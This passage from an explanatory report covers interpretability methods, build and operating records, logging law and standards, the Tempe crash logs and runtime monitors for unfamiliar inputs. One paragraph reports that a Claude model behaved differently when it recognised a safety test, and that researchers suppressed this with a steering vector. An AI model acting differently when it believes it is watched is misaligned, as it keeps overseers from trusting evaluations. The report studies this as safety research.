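*Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents an open software library for finding such circuits, and Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations. But Barez and colleagues found few other studies that use cross-layer transcoders, probably because these are hard to train and work with.

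Sparse weight decomposition, the method of Yan and colleagues that replaces a weight table W with the product of two sparse tables A and B, avoids most of this cost. It looks for the tables that minimise the average of

‖hW − hAB‖²

over activations h from real text, with a limit on the number of nonzero weights. This puts the few available connections where the model needs them. A version that uses no text at all works from W alone. The method also applies to the weight tables of attention layers, whereas transcoders cover only the MLP layers.

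Researchers can ablate each unit between A and B separately. Yan and colleagues ranked the units by their estimated effect on a task, such as choosing the right pronoun. They tested sufficiency by keeping the top units and ablating all the others, and necessity by doing the reverse.

Circuits from different methods were compared only when the replacements predicted text almost equally well, because a cruder replacement might otherwise seem to have simpler circuits. Splitting W exactly into two dense tables did not make the circuits smaller, so the method's advantage comes from the sparse connections.

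The decomposition is still an approximation of the model, and a unit with few connections may have no meaning a person would recognise. Drori's pruned circuits were also small, and some followed a rule that the full model did not use. Small circuits therefore need the same causal tests as large ones.

### Complete or partial understanding

Because of these limits, researchers disagree about what the field should aim for. Barez and colleagues call the two positions ambitious and pragmatic interpretability. Leo Gao, lead author of OpenAI's work on sparse models, defends the ambitious one. Its supporters want to reverse-engineer a network completely, because a partial account can't rule out a dangerous mechanism in the unexamined part. Gao accepts that current tools fall far short of this, and proposes starting with loose measures of success and tightening them as methods improve.

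Neel Nanda, one of the inventors of the transcoder, and his colleagues take the pragmatic position that researchers can make AI safer without a full account of a network's computation. They argue that researchers should choose tasks on which they can measure progress with today's models, and they accept methods that don't look inside the network if those work better.

For example, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it recognised a safety test. Researchers found a steering vector, a list of numbers that they add to the model's activations, which suppressed this recognition. They could then observe how the model behaved when it didn't recognise the test, although they couldn't fully explain how it recognised tests.

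One objection to the ambitious goal is its cost. Barez and colleagues consider cross-layer transcoders intractable for frontier models, and they warn that money spent on them cannot go to other safety measures. It may also be hard to know when an explanation is complete. A 2023 paper proposed an explanation of how small networks learn certain operations from abstract algebra. A 2024 paper argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a 2025 paper showed that both were incomplete. Supporters of the ambitious goal could reply that each explanation improved on the last, but these networks were tiny compared with a language model.

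Pragmatic tools also have weaknesses. A steering vector that works on test prompts can stop working on other inputs without warning. Tools that read activations don't always add information. In one study that Barez and colleagues cite, AI agents with such tools predicted a model's behaviour no better than agents that had only transcripts of its conversations. This result supports the pragmatists' willingness to use other methods, but it also means that tools offering a partial view of a model's internals must be shown to be more useful than simpler tests.

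Which goal is better depends on the claim engineers need to support. To explain a fault, they need to find one mechanism and show that changing it changes the output, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the extra verses. Partial tools can sometimes do this now. To claim that a model contains no mechanism for deceiving its users, they would have to account for the whole network, and no existing method comes close to doing that. Barez and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report how much of the network they examined, and to say that they found no such mechanism in that part, not that none exists.

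## What should be recorded about how a system was built and what it did?

Engineers can keep records of a system without understanding its internal computation. The build record covers the data, code and settings they used to make the system and the model versions that resulted. The operating record covers what the system did in use, including its inputs, outputs and errors, and any human interventions. Each entry in the operating record should identify the model version that was running, so that an investigator can trace a bad output back to the training data.

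### The build record

File names make poor identifiers because "training_data_final" may refer to one file in March and another in June. A more reliable identifier is a hash, a fixed-length number that a function such as SHA-256 computes from the file's contents. Changing a single character changes the hash, and in practice nobody can find two different files with the same one.

A basic build record fits on one page. It contains the hash of the dataset, the version of the code, the settings and random seed, the versions of the supporting software, and the hash of the finished weights. The hash of the weights matters because repeating the training would produce different ones.

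The AAI Institute's *Record-keeping* matches common engineering tools to the logging duties in EU law. Data versioning gives each dataset a unique identifier, and experiment tracking links a model to its training data. Orchestration software, which runs the steps of a pipeline in order, gives each run an identifier that engineers can use to reconstruct how they built the model.

Investigators can also follow the same links from a dataset to the models trained on it. If every build record contained the hashes of its datasets, finding the models trained on LAION-5B would be a simple lookup, at least among developers who shared their records.

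### Tracing an output back through a pipeline

*Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Shankar and Parameswaran, 2021) describes how to trace a single prediction, using the example of a model that predicts whether a New York taxi passenger will tip more than 20% of the fare. One part of the pipeline trains the model and another uses it. Both parts clean the data and calculate features, the model's input columns.

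In their tool, mltrace, engineers add a short annotation to each component's code that names the variables holding its inputs and outputs. Every time the component runs, the tool logs them automatically. The engineers don't have to rewrite the pipeline for a particular framework. The log might look like this:

| Run | Component | Read | Wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Cleaning | January rides | Clean rides A |
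| 102 | Feature calculation | Clean rides A | Features A |
| 103 | Training | Features A | Model M |
| 208 | Cleaning | Today's rides | Clean rides B |
| 209 | Feature calculation | Clean rides B | Features B |
| 210 | Prediction | Features B, Model M | Prediction P |

When someone asks about prediction P, the tool searches the log for the run that wrote it, run 210. From that run, it follows Features B back through runs 209 and 208 to today's rides, then Model M back through runs 103, 102 and 101 to the January data. It builds the trace only on request, so nobody has to maintain a map of the pipeline.

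Such traces are useful because many faults in these pipelines produce no error message. In one of Shankar and Parameswaran's examples, an engineer switches to a better map service that returns distances in kilometres instead of miles, and every value still looks plausible. The trace leads to the component that reads the distances, but an engineer also needs some of that component's outputs from before and after the switch to recognise the fault.

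They also describe a real case, with some details changed for confidentiality. A mobile app used about 20 models to make recommendations, each with around 10,000 features. The program that updated the user features had not run successfully for weeks, so the models kept reading old values and did badly for people who had recently signed up. A drop in accuracy revealed that something was wrong, and a tool that compared each feature with its history showed that more and more user features were missing.

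### Following one training example

A trace through mltrace ends at a dataset. FG-Trac, a system by Chen and colleagues, tracks the individual examples within a dataset. It logs whether each example was used for training or testing, when the pipeline used it, and with which version of the model. It also estimates how much each training example influenced a given prediction.

The estimate compares gradients, which are the lists of numbers, one per parameter, that training uses to lower the loss. If two examples have similar gradients, a training step that lowers the loss on one also tends to lower it on the other. FG-Trac saves the model at several checkpoints c during training, multiplies the two gradients number by number at each checkpoint, and adds everything up:

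I(s → t) = Σ_c ∇ℓ(θ_c, t) · ∇ℓ(θ_c, s)

Here, s is the training example, t is the case in question, θ_c are the parameters at checkpoint c, ℓ is the loss, and ∇ℓ is its gradient. Suppose a model has two parameters and two checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Gradient for t | Gradient for s | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | (1, −1) | 3 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 2) | −0.5 |
| Total | | | 2.5 |

The total is positive, so overall s pushed the model towards the right answer for t, although at the second checkpoint it pushed the model slightly away from that answer.

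A reviewer can interpret these links, unlike the links from examples to weights that Aravantinos and Diehl rejected. A doctor, for instance, can judge whether an influential scan resembles the patient's. But the score is an estimate. Engineers would have to retrain the model without the example to find out what it would have predicted.

The influence scores also require the most computation, which grows with the product of the numbers of checkpoints, training examples, predictions under study and parameters. With 5 checkpoints, 10,000 examples, 100 predictions and a million parameters, that is 5 trillion multiplications. This is manageable, but the computation becomes unmanageable for a language model with billions of parameters and trillions of words of training text. Chen and colleagues tested the system on an image network and on a network that combines several types of medical data, and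 it did not reduce the accuracy of either.

### Making later changes visible

A company that faces a lawsuit has a motive to edit its logs. Hashes can make such edits detectable if each new hash covers both the new entry and the previous hash:

h₁ = H(entry 1)

h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁)

h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂)

If someone changes entry 1, h₁ no longer matches it. Correcting h₁ makes h₂ wrong, and correcting h₂ makes h₃ wrong. The company could still hide the change by recalculating the whole chain, so it has to deposit the latest hash with someone it doesn't control, such as a regulator. An auditor can later recalculate the chain and compare the result with the deposited hash.

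Chen and colleagues build a Merkle tree by hashing the log's entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until only one hash, the root, remains. To check that one entry among a million belongs to the log, an auditor needs only that entry and about 20 hashes, not anyone else's data. FG-Trac deposits the root on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single participant can rewrite unnoticed.

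These techniques don't prove that an entry was true. If a faulty sensor reports 40 metres instead of 30, the chain protects the wrong number. They also don't reveal events that the software never logged, and a company that deposits a hash every midnight can edit the day's entries until then. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such techniques protect records but don't determine which events belong in them.

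### A draft standard for logs in operation

*Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), ISO/IEC's draft of international standard ISO/IEC 24970, requires developers to consider risk when they decide which events to detect, which of those are relevant and which to log. They have to justify their criteria in the technical documentation. They also have to document what the system does when the log's memory is full.

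The draft groups the triggers for a log entry into three kinds:

| Kind of trigger | Examples |
|---|---|
| Operation | Software errors, outlier inputs, possible attacks, users' requests and their outcomes |
| Automated monitoring | Signs of bias, inputs outside the intended domain, drift |
| Human oversight | Manual interventions, audits |

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, lists the content the draft requires. An entry for an error includes its code, message, severity, impact and context. It also includes how the system handled the error: the operation that failed, any retries, the fallback it used, whom it notified and how it recovered. The entry also includes times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers.

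An entry for the braking system described earlier, whose perception module is reliable only without rain or snow, could look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Time | 2026-11-14T07:42:18.310+01:00 |
| Source | Perception module, version 4.2, weights hash 9f3c… |
| Event | Input outside the intended domain |
| Severity | Warning |
| Data | Rain detected, measured distance 31 metres |
| Handling | Driver notified, measurement passed on with a warning |
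| Encounter | 58213 |
| Previous entry's hash | c07a… |

An investigator can see that the perception module's guarantee did not apply, because it was raining. The encounter number links the entry to the controller and brake entries, which should show a command for full braking, since 31 is below the limit of 32. The weights hash leads to the build record. The draft requires links between entries where they are needed to manage risk and are technically feasible.

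According to VDE, companies need to keep logs long term only if the law or a regulator requires it. They must define who may read, write or delete entries. Outsiders get access only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion.

According to the draft's introduction, developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". What matters can also change as users' needs and operating conditions change, and the draft doesn't settle whether a system could adapt its own logging or a person would have to reconfigure it. An investigator can't go back and log an event that nobody had considered relevant. Shankar and Parameswaran want engineers to be able to ask new questions about a system's past behaviour without collecting new data, which requires logging more than the known risks justify.

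CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (EN 18229-1) is a European companion to the international text and adapts it to EU law. It has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log, and it bases how long logs must be kept on the possible harm. If that harm is irreversible, the company must keep the logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and find its cause.

Neither standard appears to have been published as of early December 2026. In June, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had become a final draft and the European one, EN 18229-1, had gone out for comment. The European catalogue StandICT still lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft. The standards distributor iTeh gives expected publication dates of 30 May 2027 for EN 18229-1 and 14 June 2027 for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970.

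### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires every high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The law distinguishes the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it professionally, such as a hospital that buys a diagnostic system.

| Article | Who | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
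| 12 | Provider | Build in automatic logging of events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, follow the system after its sale, and monitor its operation |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system according to the instructions for use, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
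| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan |

Other laws can change the retention periods in Article 19, *Automatically generated logs*, and Article 26. Six months is short for some disputes. For example, a rejected job applicant may not suspect discrimination until much later.

Article 12 states the purposes of logging, but the AAI Institute points out that it does not specify which data to record. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as a camera system used to find wanted people in a crowd. Logs for these systems must at least cover the start and end of each use, the database searched, the inputs that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

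CEN-CENELEC's draft interprets "traceability" in Article 12 narrowly. The logs must let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A system can meet this requirement even if it gives a wrong answer that nobody can explain.

These duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them, partly because the standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the new dates are:

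- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or policing
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices

A company that follows a harmonised standard, one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. Only one such standard for the AI Act existed by October 2026, and Ingenieros.es (2026) identifies it as EN 18286, on quality management. If EN 18229-1 appears on schedule, companies with stand-alone systems will have about six months to apply it.

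The amendment also gave providers more freedom in planning how to monitor their systems after sale. They still need a plan, but the European Commission will publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027 instead of a binding form, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. Industrial machinery leaves the full high-risk regime, but a commentary on *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, notes that the Commission must write the duties from Articles 19 and 72 into the machinery rules.

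### What the logs revealed about the Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in automated mode, with an operator behind the wheel, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its investigation in 2019 as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The Board could reconstruct how the system had interpreted her because the test car had recorded detailed perception data.

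| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar, a laser scanner) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
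| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary and partly in the car's path, so the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path, too late to steer around it, one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Delay ends, system begins to slow the car and sounds an alert |
| 0.02 | | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The system detected her early enough for the car to stop. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away, nearly twice the distance a car needs to stop from 44 miles per hour (about 20 metres per second) on a dry road. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history and treated it as new.

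For example, suppose a person walks towards the car's path and is 6.0, then 5.3, then 4.6 metres from it at half-second intervals. The three positions imply a speed of 1.4 metres per second, so the person will reach the path in about 3.3 seconds. If the software deletes the first two positions, it has only an object 4.6 metres away and cannot calculate its speed, so it predicts that the object will stay there.

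When the classification stayed the same long enough, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and it wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also added the delay at 1.2 seconds so that the car wouldn't brake hard for false alarms.

Every component did what its designers had programmed or trained it to do, so none of these steps was a software error in the ordinary sense. A log of errors alone would not have included the changing classifications, whose importance became clear only in operation.

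The log did not record that the operator had been watching a television programme on her phone. Investigators learned this from a camera inside the car and a streaming service's records. The Board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

The log also didn't show why the classifier kept switching between "vehicle" and "other". People had written the rule that deleted the tracking history, so investigators could trace the wrong predictions to it and Uber could change it. But the classifications came from the perception system, and a list of its outputs doesn't show which features of the scene caused each switch.

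Detailed logs let Uber test its revised software on the recorded sensor data. Uber reported that the software recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The replay is good evidence only up to the moment braking began, because the recorded data doesn't reflect the car slowing down.

### Recorders in automated vehicles

Production cars don't keep such detailed logs for investigators by default. UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in January 2021, was the first binding international rule for cars that drive themselves under certain conditions. It covers automated lane keeping and requires a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD).

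The DSSAD makes an entry whenever the automated system switches on or off, signals the driver to take over, begins or ends an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or has a severe failure. Each entry gives the date, the time to within a second and, where one applies, the reason. Investigators must be able to identify the software version that was running, and manufacturers must protect the data against manipulation. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest.

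A separate device, the event data recorder, stores physical data about a crash. Under UN Regulation No. 160, this includes speed and braking for the five seconds before impact.

In a crash like the one in Tempe, these two recorders would show that the automated system was on, that the operator intervened at the last moment, and how fast the car was going. That would establish who or what was driving, which is the DSSAD's main purpose. Neither device has to record how the system classified the objects around the car, so their data would not include the discarded tracking history.

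### The cost of keeping more

Data volume is the obvious reason not to log everything. A single high-definition camera produces about 670 gigabytes of uncompressed video per hour, whereas ten short log entries per second come to less than 20 megabytes. Volume can be a problem for other kinds of data too. Shankar recalls a start-up that had to purge its machine-learning pipeline's logs every few months.

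Shankar and Parameswaran suggest keeping summaries and random samples. In reservoir sampling, a log with room for k predictions stores the first k. After that, it stores the nth prediction with probability k/n, replacing a randomly chosen one already in the log, so every prediction so far is equally likely to be there. This works well for noticing that a feature has gone wrong for many users. It is nearly useless for an individual complaint, because if the log holds 1,000 of a million predictions, the chance that it contains the disputed one is 1 in 1,000.

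The ISO/IEC draft warns that logging can also slow a system down. A car reacts later if it waits for each entry to reach permanent storage before it acts. But if it doesn't wait, a crash that cuts the power may destroy the last entries, which investigators need most.

Privacy conflicts with nearly every other aim. The inputs that best explain a decision about a person are often medical, financial or biometric data. FG-Trac replaces each person's identifier with its hash, but this protects people only if the identifiers are hard to guess. If they are ten-digit patient numbers, anyone can hash all ten billion possibilities on an ordinary computer and look up the matches. Adding a key to each identifier before hashing prevents this, as long as the key stays secret.

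One compromise is to record everything temporarily and save it permanently only when something unusual happens, as a car's event data recorder does in a crash. This limits how much data a company holds, including personal data. But unlike a collision, which is easy to detect, a strange camera image or an unfamiliar kind of patient may go undetected, and the system then overwrites the data that would have explained its mistake.

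## How can a system notice that conditions are not the ones it was built for?

Engineers detect unfamiliar conditions with a monitor, a separate mechanism that observes a running system and signals when a stated condition no longer holds. The signal can make the system save its data, and can also warn the people who rely on it. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and the Swiss flight-software company Daedalean, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) analyse a camera system that helps pilots spot other aircraft. If the system stops working, they class the failure as minor when the crew gets a warning, and as hazardous when the crew gets no warning and another aircraft is a threat.

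### Three conditions to check

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three conditions that a monitor can check. The first is whether the system is inside its operating domain, the conditions its designers meant it to work in. The second is whether the input resembles the training data. Researchers call inputs that don't "out-of-distribution". The third is whether the model is likely to be wrong about this particular input, for whatever reason.

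Their example is a network that finds the runway in a camera image while an aircraft is landing. Its operating domain covers distances of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway (about 150 metres to 5.6 kilometres) and up to 4 degrees to either side of the approach path. It also requires clear daylight and a fully visible runway. The following invented cases show how some of the three conditions can hold while others fail.

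| Situation | Inside the operating domain? | Like the training images? | Network right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary view, but from 5 degrees to the side | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pale desert runway, unlike any in the training set | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ordinary view, but the network marks a nearby road | Yes | Yes | No |

The network is wrong only about the road, but the crew shouldn't rely on it from 5 degrees to the side, because nobody designed it for that position.

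Engineers usually try to collect training data that matches the operating domain, but the match can be poor. In the dataset that Dario and colleagues used, only 64% of the 12,212 training images showed a view from inside the domain, so they discarded the rest.

Inputs can also be unusual in different ways. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a car whose network has no category for dogs. Snow or a camera fault can change how familiar objects look, and familiar objects can appear in unfamiliar ways, as when a truck has overturned. An attacker might paint black lines on the road to make the network detect a lane. A backup sensor may help if the camera is faulty, but no improvement to the image will help a network classify an object it has no category for.

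### Checks on the input

*Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, a November 2025 survey by Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, groups monitors by whether they observe a network's inputs, internal activations or outputs.

Checking the operating domain usually takes extra sensors. In the landing example, satellite navigation supplies the aircraft's position, inertial sensors supply its angles, and a short list of rules compares them with the limits. Such rules are easier to verify than a learned monitor, but they cover only what the sensors measure. Dario and colleagues' monitor, for instance, can't rule out fog because their dataset contains no weather information.

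Other checks use the image itself. Cima and colleagues suggest measuring brightness (the average intensity of the pixels), contrast (the standard deviation of their grey values) and entropy, which is high if the image has a rich texture. The usual formula for entropy is

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the share of pixels with grey value k. An evenly grey image has an entropy of 0, and one that uses 256 grey values equally has an entropy of 8. The monitor learns the normal range of each property from the training images and raises an alarm if a new image falls outside any of them.

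Where and when the program measures these properties matters. A distant helicopter may occupy one pixel of a 12-megapixel image, so an average over the whole image reveals little about the part of the sky around it. Many systems also correct the brightness of an image before passing it to the network. A dark image that has been brightened can pass a brightness check even though it contains less information than a normal one.

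A few properties can't describe everything that might be strange about an image, but a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, too many for most statistical tests. An autoencoder is a network that reduces them by passing the image x through a narrow middle layer, then reconstructs the image as x̂. Because it was trained only on the training images, the error ‖x − x̂‖² tends to be larger for unfamiliar ones. Cima and colleagues warn that tests on the compressed images can show that the originals have the wrong distribution but can't rule it out, because compression may have removed the difference that matters.

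### Checks on activations

A monitor can also compare a network's activations with those that the training images produced. One common score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average:

D(h) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Here h is the list of activations in a late layer, μ_c is its average over the training images of class c, and Σ describes how much each activation varies and how the activations vary together. Suppose two activations vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.25. An input that is 2 above average on only the first has a score of 2² / 4 = 1, while one that is 2 above average on only the second has a score of 2² / 0.25 = 16, because the second activation normally hardly changes.

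A simpler method records the lowest and highest value of each activation during training, lᵢ and uᵢ, and raises an alarm unless

lᵢ ≤ hᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every unit i

These limits form a box around the training activations. One large box would contain a lot of empty space, so engineers usually divide the activations into groups and draw a box around each group.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) improved the monitor with a simple change: they built the boxes only from correctly classified training images. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and the activations for such images often lay far from the rest, which stretched the boxes. Leaving these images out raised the share of the network's errors that the monitor caught from 75% to 77%, without a higher proportion of false alarms.

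All these methods depend on what the network has learned to represent. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could pick out dogs. The AUC was 0.54, barely better than chance. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so its activations for the two overlapped.

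### Checks on the output

A classifier gives each class a score vᵢ and converts the scores into numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = e^(vᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(vⱼ)

The simplest output check raises an alarm if the highest probability is low. The energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the model's scores, also depends on how large those scores are overall. Scores of 5, 1 and 0 give a highest probability of 97.6% and an energy score of 5.02. Scores of 0, −4 and −5 give the same highest probability but an energy score of only 0.02, which is a reason for suspicion that the simplest check would miss.

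Engineers call these numbers probabilities, but they may not match how often the network is right. A network is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Cima and colleagues note that modern networks are often poorly calibrated. Engineers can rescale the confidences using held-out data, but the correction holds only for inputs like those data.

Another approach is to train several models and compare their answers:

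disagreement = H(average of the models' probabilities) − average of each model's H

where H is entropy again, now calculated over the classes. Suppose two models choose between "aircraft" and "bird". If both give each class 50%, the disagreement is 1 − 1 = 0. If one gives "aircraft" 90% and the other gives it 10%, their average is still 50%, but each model's own entropy is only 0.47, so the disagreement is 0.53. Both models may be unsure because the image is blurred, which more training data wouldn't change. If they are confident and disagree, they have probably seen too few images of this kind.

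Disagreement among the models should therefore be a good sign of unfamiliar inputs, but Li and colleagues point out that the models become more alike as the amount of ordinary training data grows, so they also agree more about inputs unlike anything in that data. Li and colleagues also tested scores based on a single model's output, using 14 image networks. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of ordinary images, these scores accepted over 60% of unusual ones on average.

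Schotschneider and colleagues conclude that no single monitor covers every risk. They rate activation checks highest for ordinary errors, unusual inputs and deliberate attacks, though these checks often need a lot of computation. They based their ratings on a review of publications, not a common test. Six of the 16 monitors they list were tested at least partly on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and results on such images are little guide to performance on a road.

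### Choosing the threshold

Most of these checks produce a score, and an engineer has to choose the threshold at which the monitor raises an alarm. A stricter threshold catches more unusual inputs but also causes more false alarms. If d is the share of unusual frames that the monitor detects, f is the share of ordinary frames that set it off, and r is the share of frames that are unusual, then

share of alarms that are correct = d × r / (d × r + f × (1 − r))

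Suppose a monitor detects 95% of unusual frames, gives a false alarm on 5% of ordinary ones, and 1 frame in 1,000 is unusual. Out of 100,000 frames, 100 are unusual and cause 95 correct alarms. The other 99,900 cause 4,995 false alarms, so 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or 1.9%, are correct. At 30 frames a second, the monitor would give about 90 false alarms a minute and fewer than two correct ones.

Whether this many false alarms is acceptable depends on what an alarm does. If an alarm only saves the frame, the monitor keeps 95% of the unusual frames and only about 5% of all the video, but if it makes the car brake, the car is unusable. To limit false alarms to one per hour, the monitor could react to only about 1 in 108,000 ordinary frames. Cima and colleagues class false traffic alerts during take-off and landing as a major failure because they add to the crew's workload at a critical time.

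Real monitors can be much worse than the one in this example. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tried to detect when a network that locates objects with lidar had missed a road user ahead of the car. When set to catch 95% of the frames with a missed object, a monitor that checked one frame at a time also raised an alarm on 82% of the other frames. Since the network missed something in 15% of frames, about 17% of the alarms would be correct, hardly better than choosing frames at random. A check on the network's confidence did worse than chance, probably because the network misses objects mostly in crowded scenes, where it is also very confident about some other objects.

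A threshold may also work differently in use than in testing. *RESCUE* (2026) describes a monitor for robots with a threshold set to give a 5% false alarm rate on validation data. In further tests, the rate was 26.5%.

### Combining frames over time

Fog or a dirty lens affects many frames in a row, whereas some false alarms last for only one. A monitor can therefore wait until several frames agree. Take the same monitor, with 95% detection and 5% false alarms per frame, and let it raise an alarm only if at least four of the last five frames look unusual. If the frames are independent, the probabilities are:

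- ordinary frames: 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.003%
- unusual frames: 5 × 0.95⁴ × 0.05 + 0.95⁵ = 97.7%

False alarms fall from 90 a minute to about one every 18 minutes, and the share of alarms that are correct rises to about 97% if unusual frames come in long stretches. However, the alarm is delayed by at least a tenth of a second, the time between the first frame and the fourth. A car at 20 metres per second travels 2 metres in that time.

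Neighbouring frames are far from independent. If a harmless shadow sets off the monitor in one frame, it will probably do so in the next four. Cima and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error in the network itself. Some errors depend on a small detail of one image and vanish when a single pixel changes, so averaging over frames removes them. Others occur because the training data contained few examples of a particular situation, and they last as long as that situation does.

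With lidar, combining frames helped only a little. When Yatbaz and colleagues gave their monitor four frames covering 1.5 seconds, its false alarm rate at 95% detection fell from 82% to 76%. In a version that read more of the network's layers, the rate fell from 83% with a single frame to 77% with a 3.5-second window.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, measures the delay as the number of steps between the start of a disturbance and the first alarm. The average was 49 steps for a detector that uses statistics of recent observations, 109 for the Mahalanobis distance, 130 for an autoencoder and 132 for disagreement among models. At 30 steps a second, those delays would last 1.6 to 4.4 seconds, and a car moving at 20 metres per second would travel 33 to 88 metres in that time. One reason for long delays is a cautious threshold. Another detector in the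 benchmark raised an alarm only when a score exceeded the highest seen in normal operation, and many unusual scores stayed below that level until late in the run.

False alarms also add up over a journey. If each frame has a 5% chance of a false alarm and frames are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm within two seconds is 95%. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that accumulates evidence from step to step and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. The threshold is set to keep the chance of any false alarm during the entire run below a fixed limit, such as 5%. This monitor checks a learned safety condition, but the same approach could also suit checks for unusual inputs.

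### Results on runway images

Dario and colleagues built one monitor for each of their three conditions. The domain monitor checks the aircraft's position and angles. The image monitor checks brightness, saturation, entropy and the number of edges. The activation monitor draws boxes around the activations from correct detections. They tested all three on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the network's training data.

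The network was wrong on about 20% of the images. This figure is high partly because the test required the network's box and the true box to overlap by at least 70% of their combined area, whereas most researchers require 50%. The table gives the results per 1,000 images.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 |
| Domain | 46 | 156 | 159 |
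| Image | 41 | 161 | 150 |
| Activation | 40 | 162 | 66 |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 |

Together, the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, and each caught mostly different ones. But they also rejected 311 correct outputs. Of the 592 outputs they accepted, 105 (18%) were wrong, so a pilot who saw only the accepted outputs would be hardly better off than with no monitor.

The network was wrong on 38% of the images that the activation monitor rejected, compared with 22% for the domain monitor and 21% for the image monitor. The last two rates are about the same as the error rate for all images, so only the activation monitor was much good at recognising errors on these images.

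The order changed when Dario and colleagues damaged the images artificially. The domain monitor doesn't apply here because the damage doesn't affect the aircraft's recorded position. The figures are again per 1,000 images.

| Damage | Network wrong | Image monitor: errors caught | Image monitor: correct outputs rejected | Activation monitor: errors caught | Activation monitor: correct outputs rejected |
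|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium fog | 261 | 199 | 587 | 57 | 86 |
| Medium frosted blur | 386 | 60 | 134 | 62 | 108 |
| Strong noise | 816 | 816 | 184 | 47 | 85 |

With strong noise, the image monitor rejected everything, which was sensible because the network was usually wrong. The activation monitor caught only 6% of the errors, because the noise also disturbed the activations that this monitor relied on. In fog, the network still found most of the runways, but the image monitor rejected most of its correct outputs. Neither monitor worked well with frosted blur, which seems to have had little effect on the four properties the image monitor measures.

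Dario and colleagues recommend running the monitors in sequence, with the domain and image checks before the network and the activation check after it. They say the monitors reject too many correct outputs for use in safety-critical systems. They chose simple methods to illustrate their categories, so better methods might reject fewer correct outputs, although the lidar results suggest that this won't be easy to achieve.

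### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

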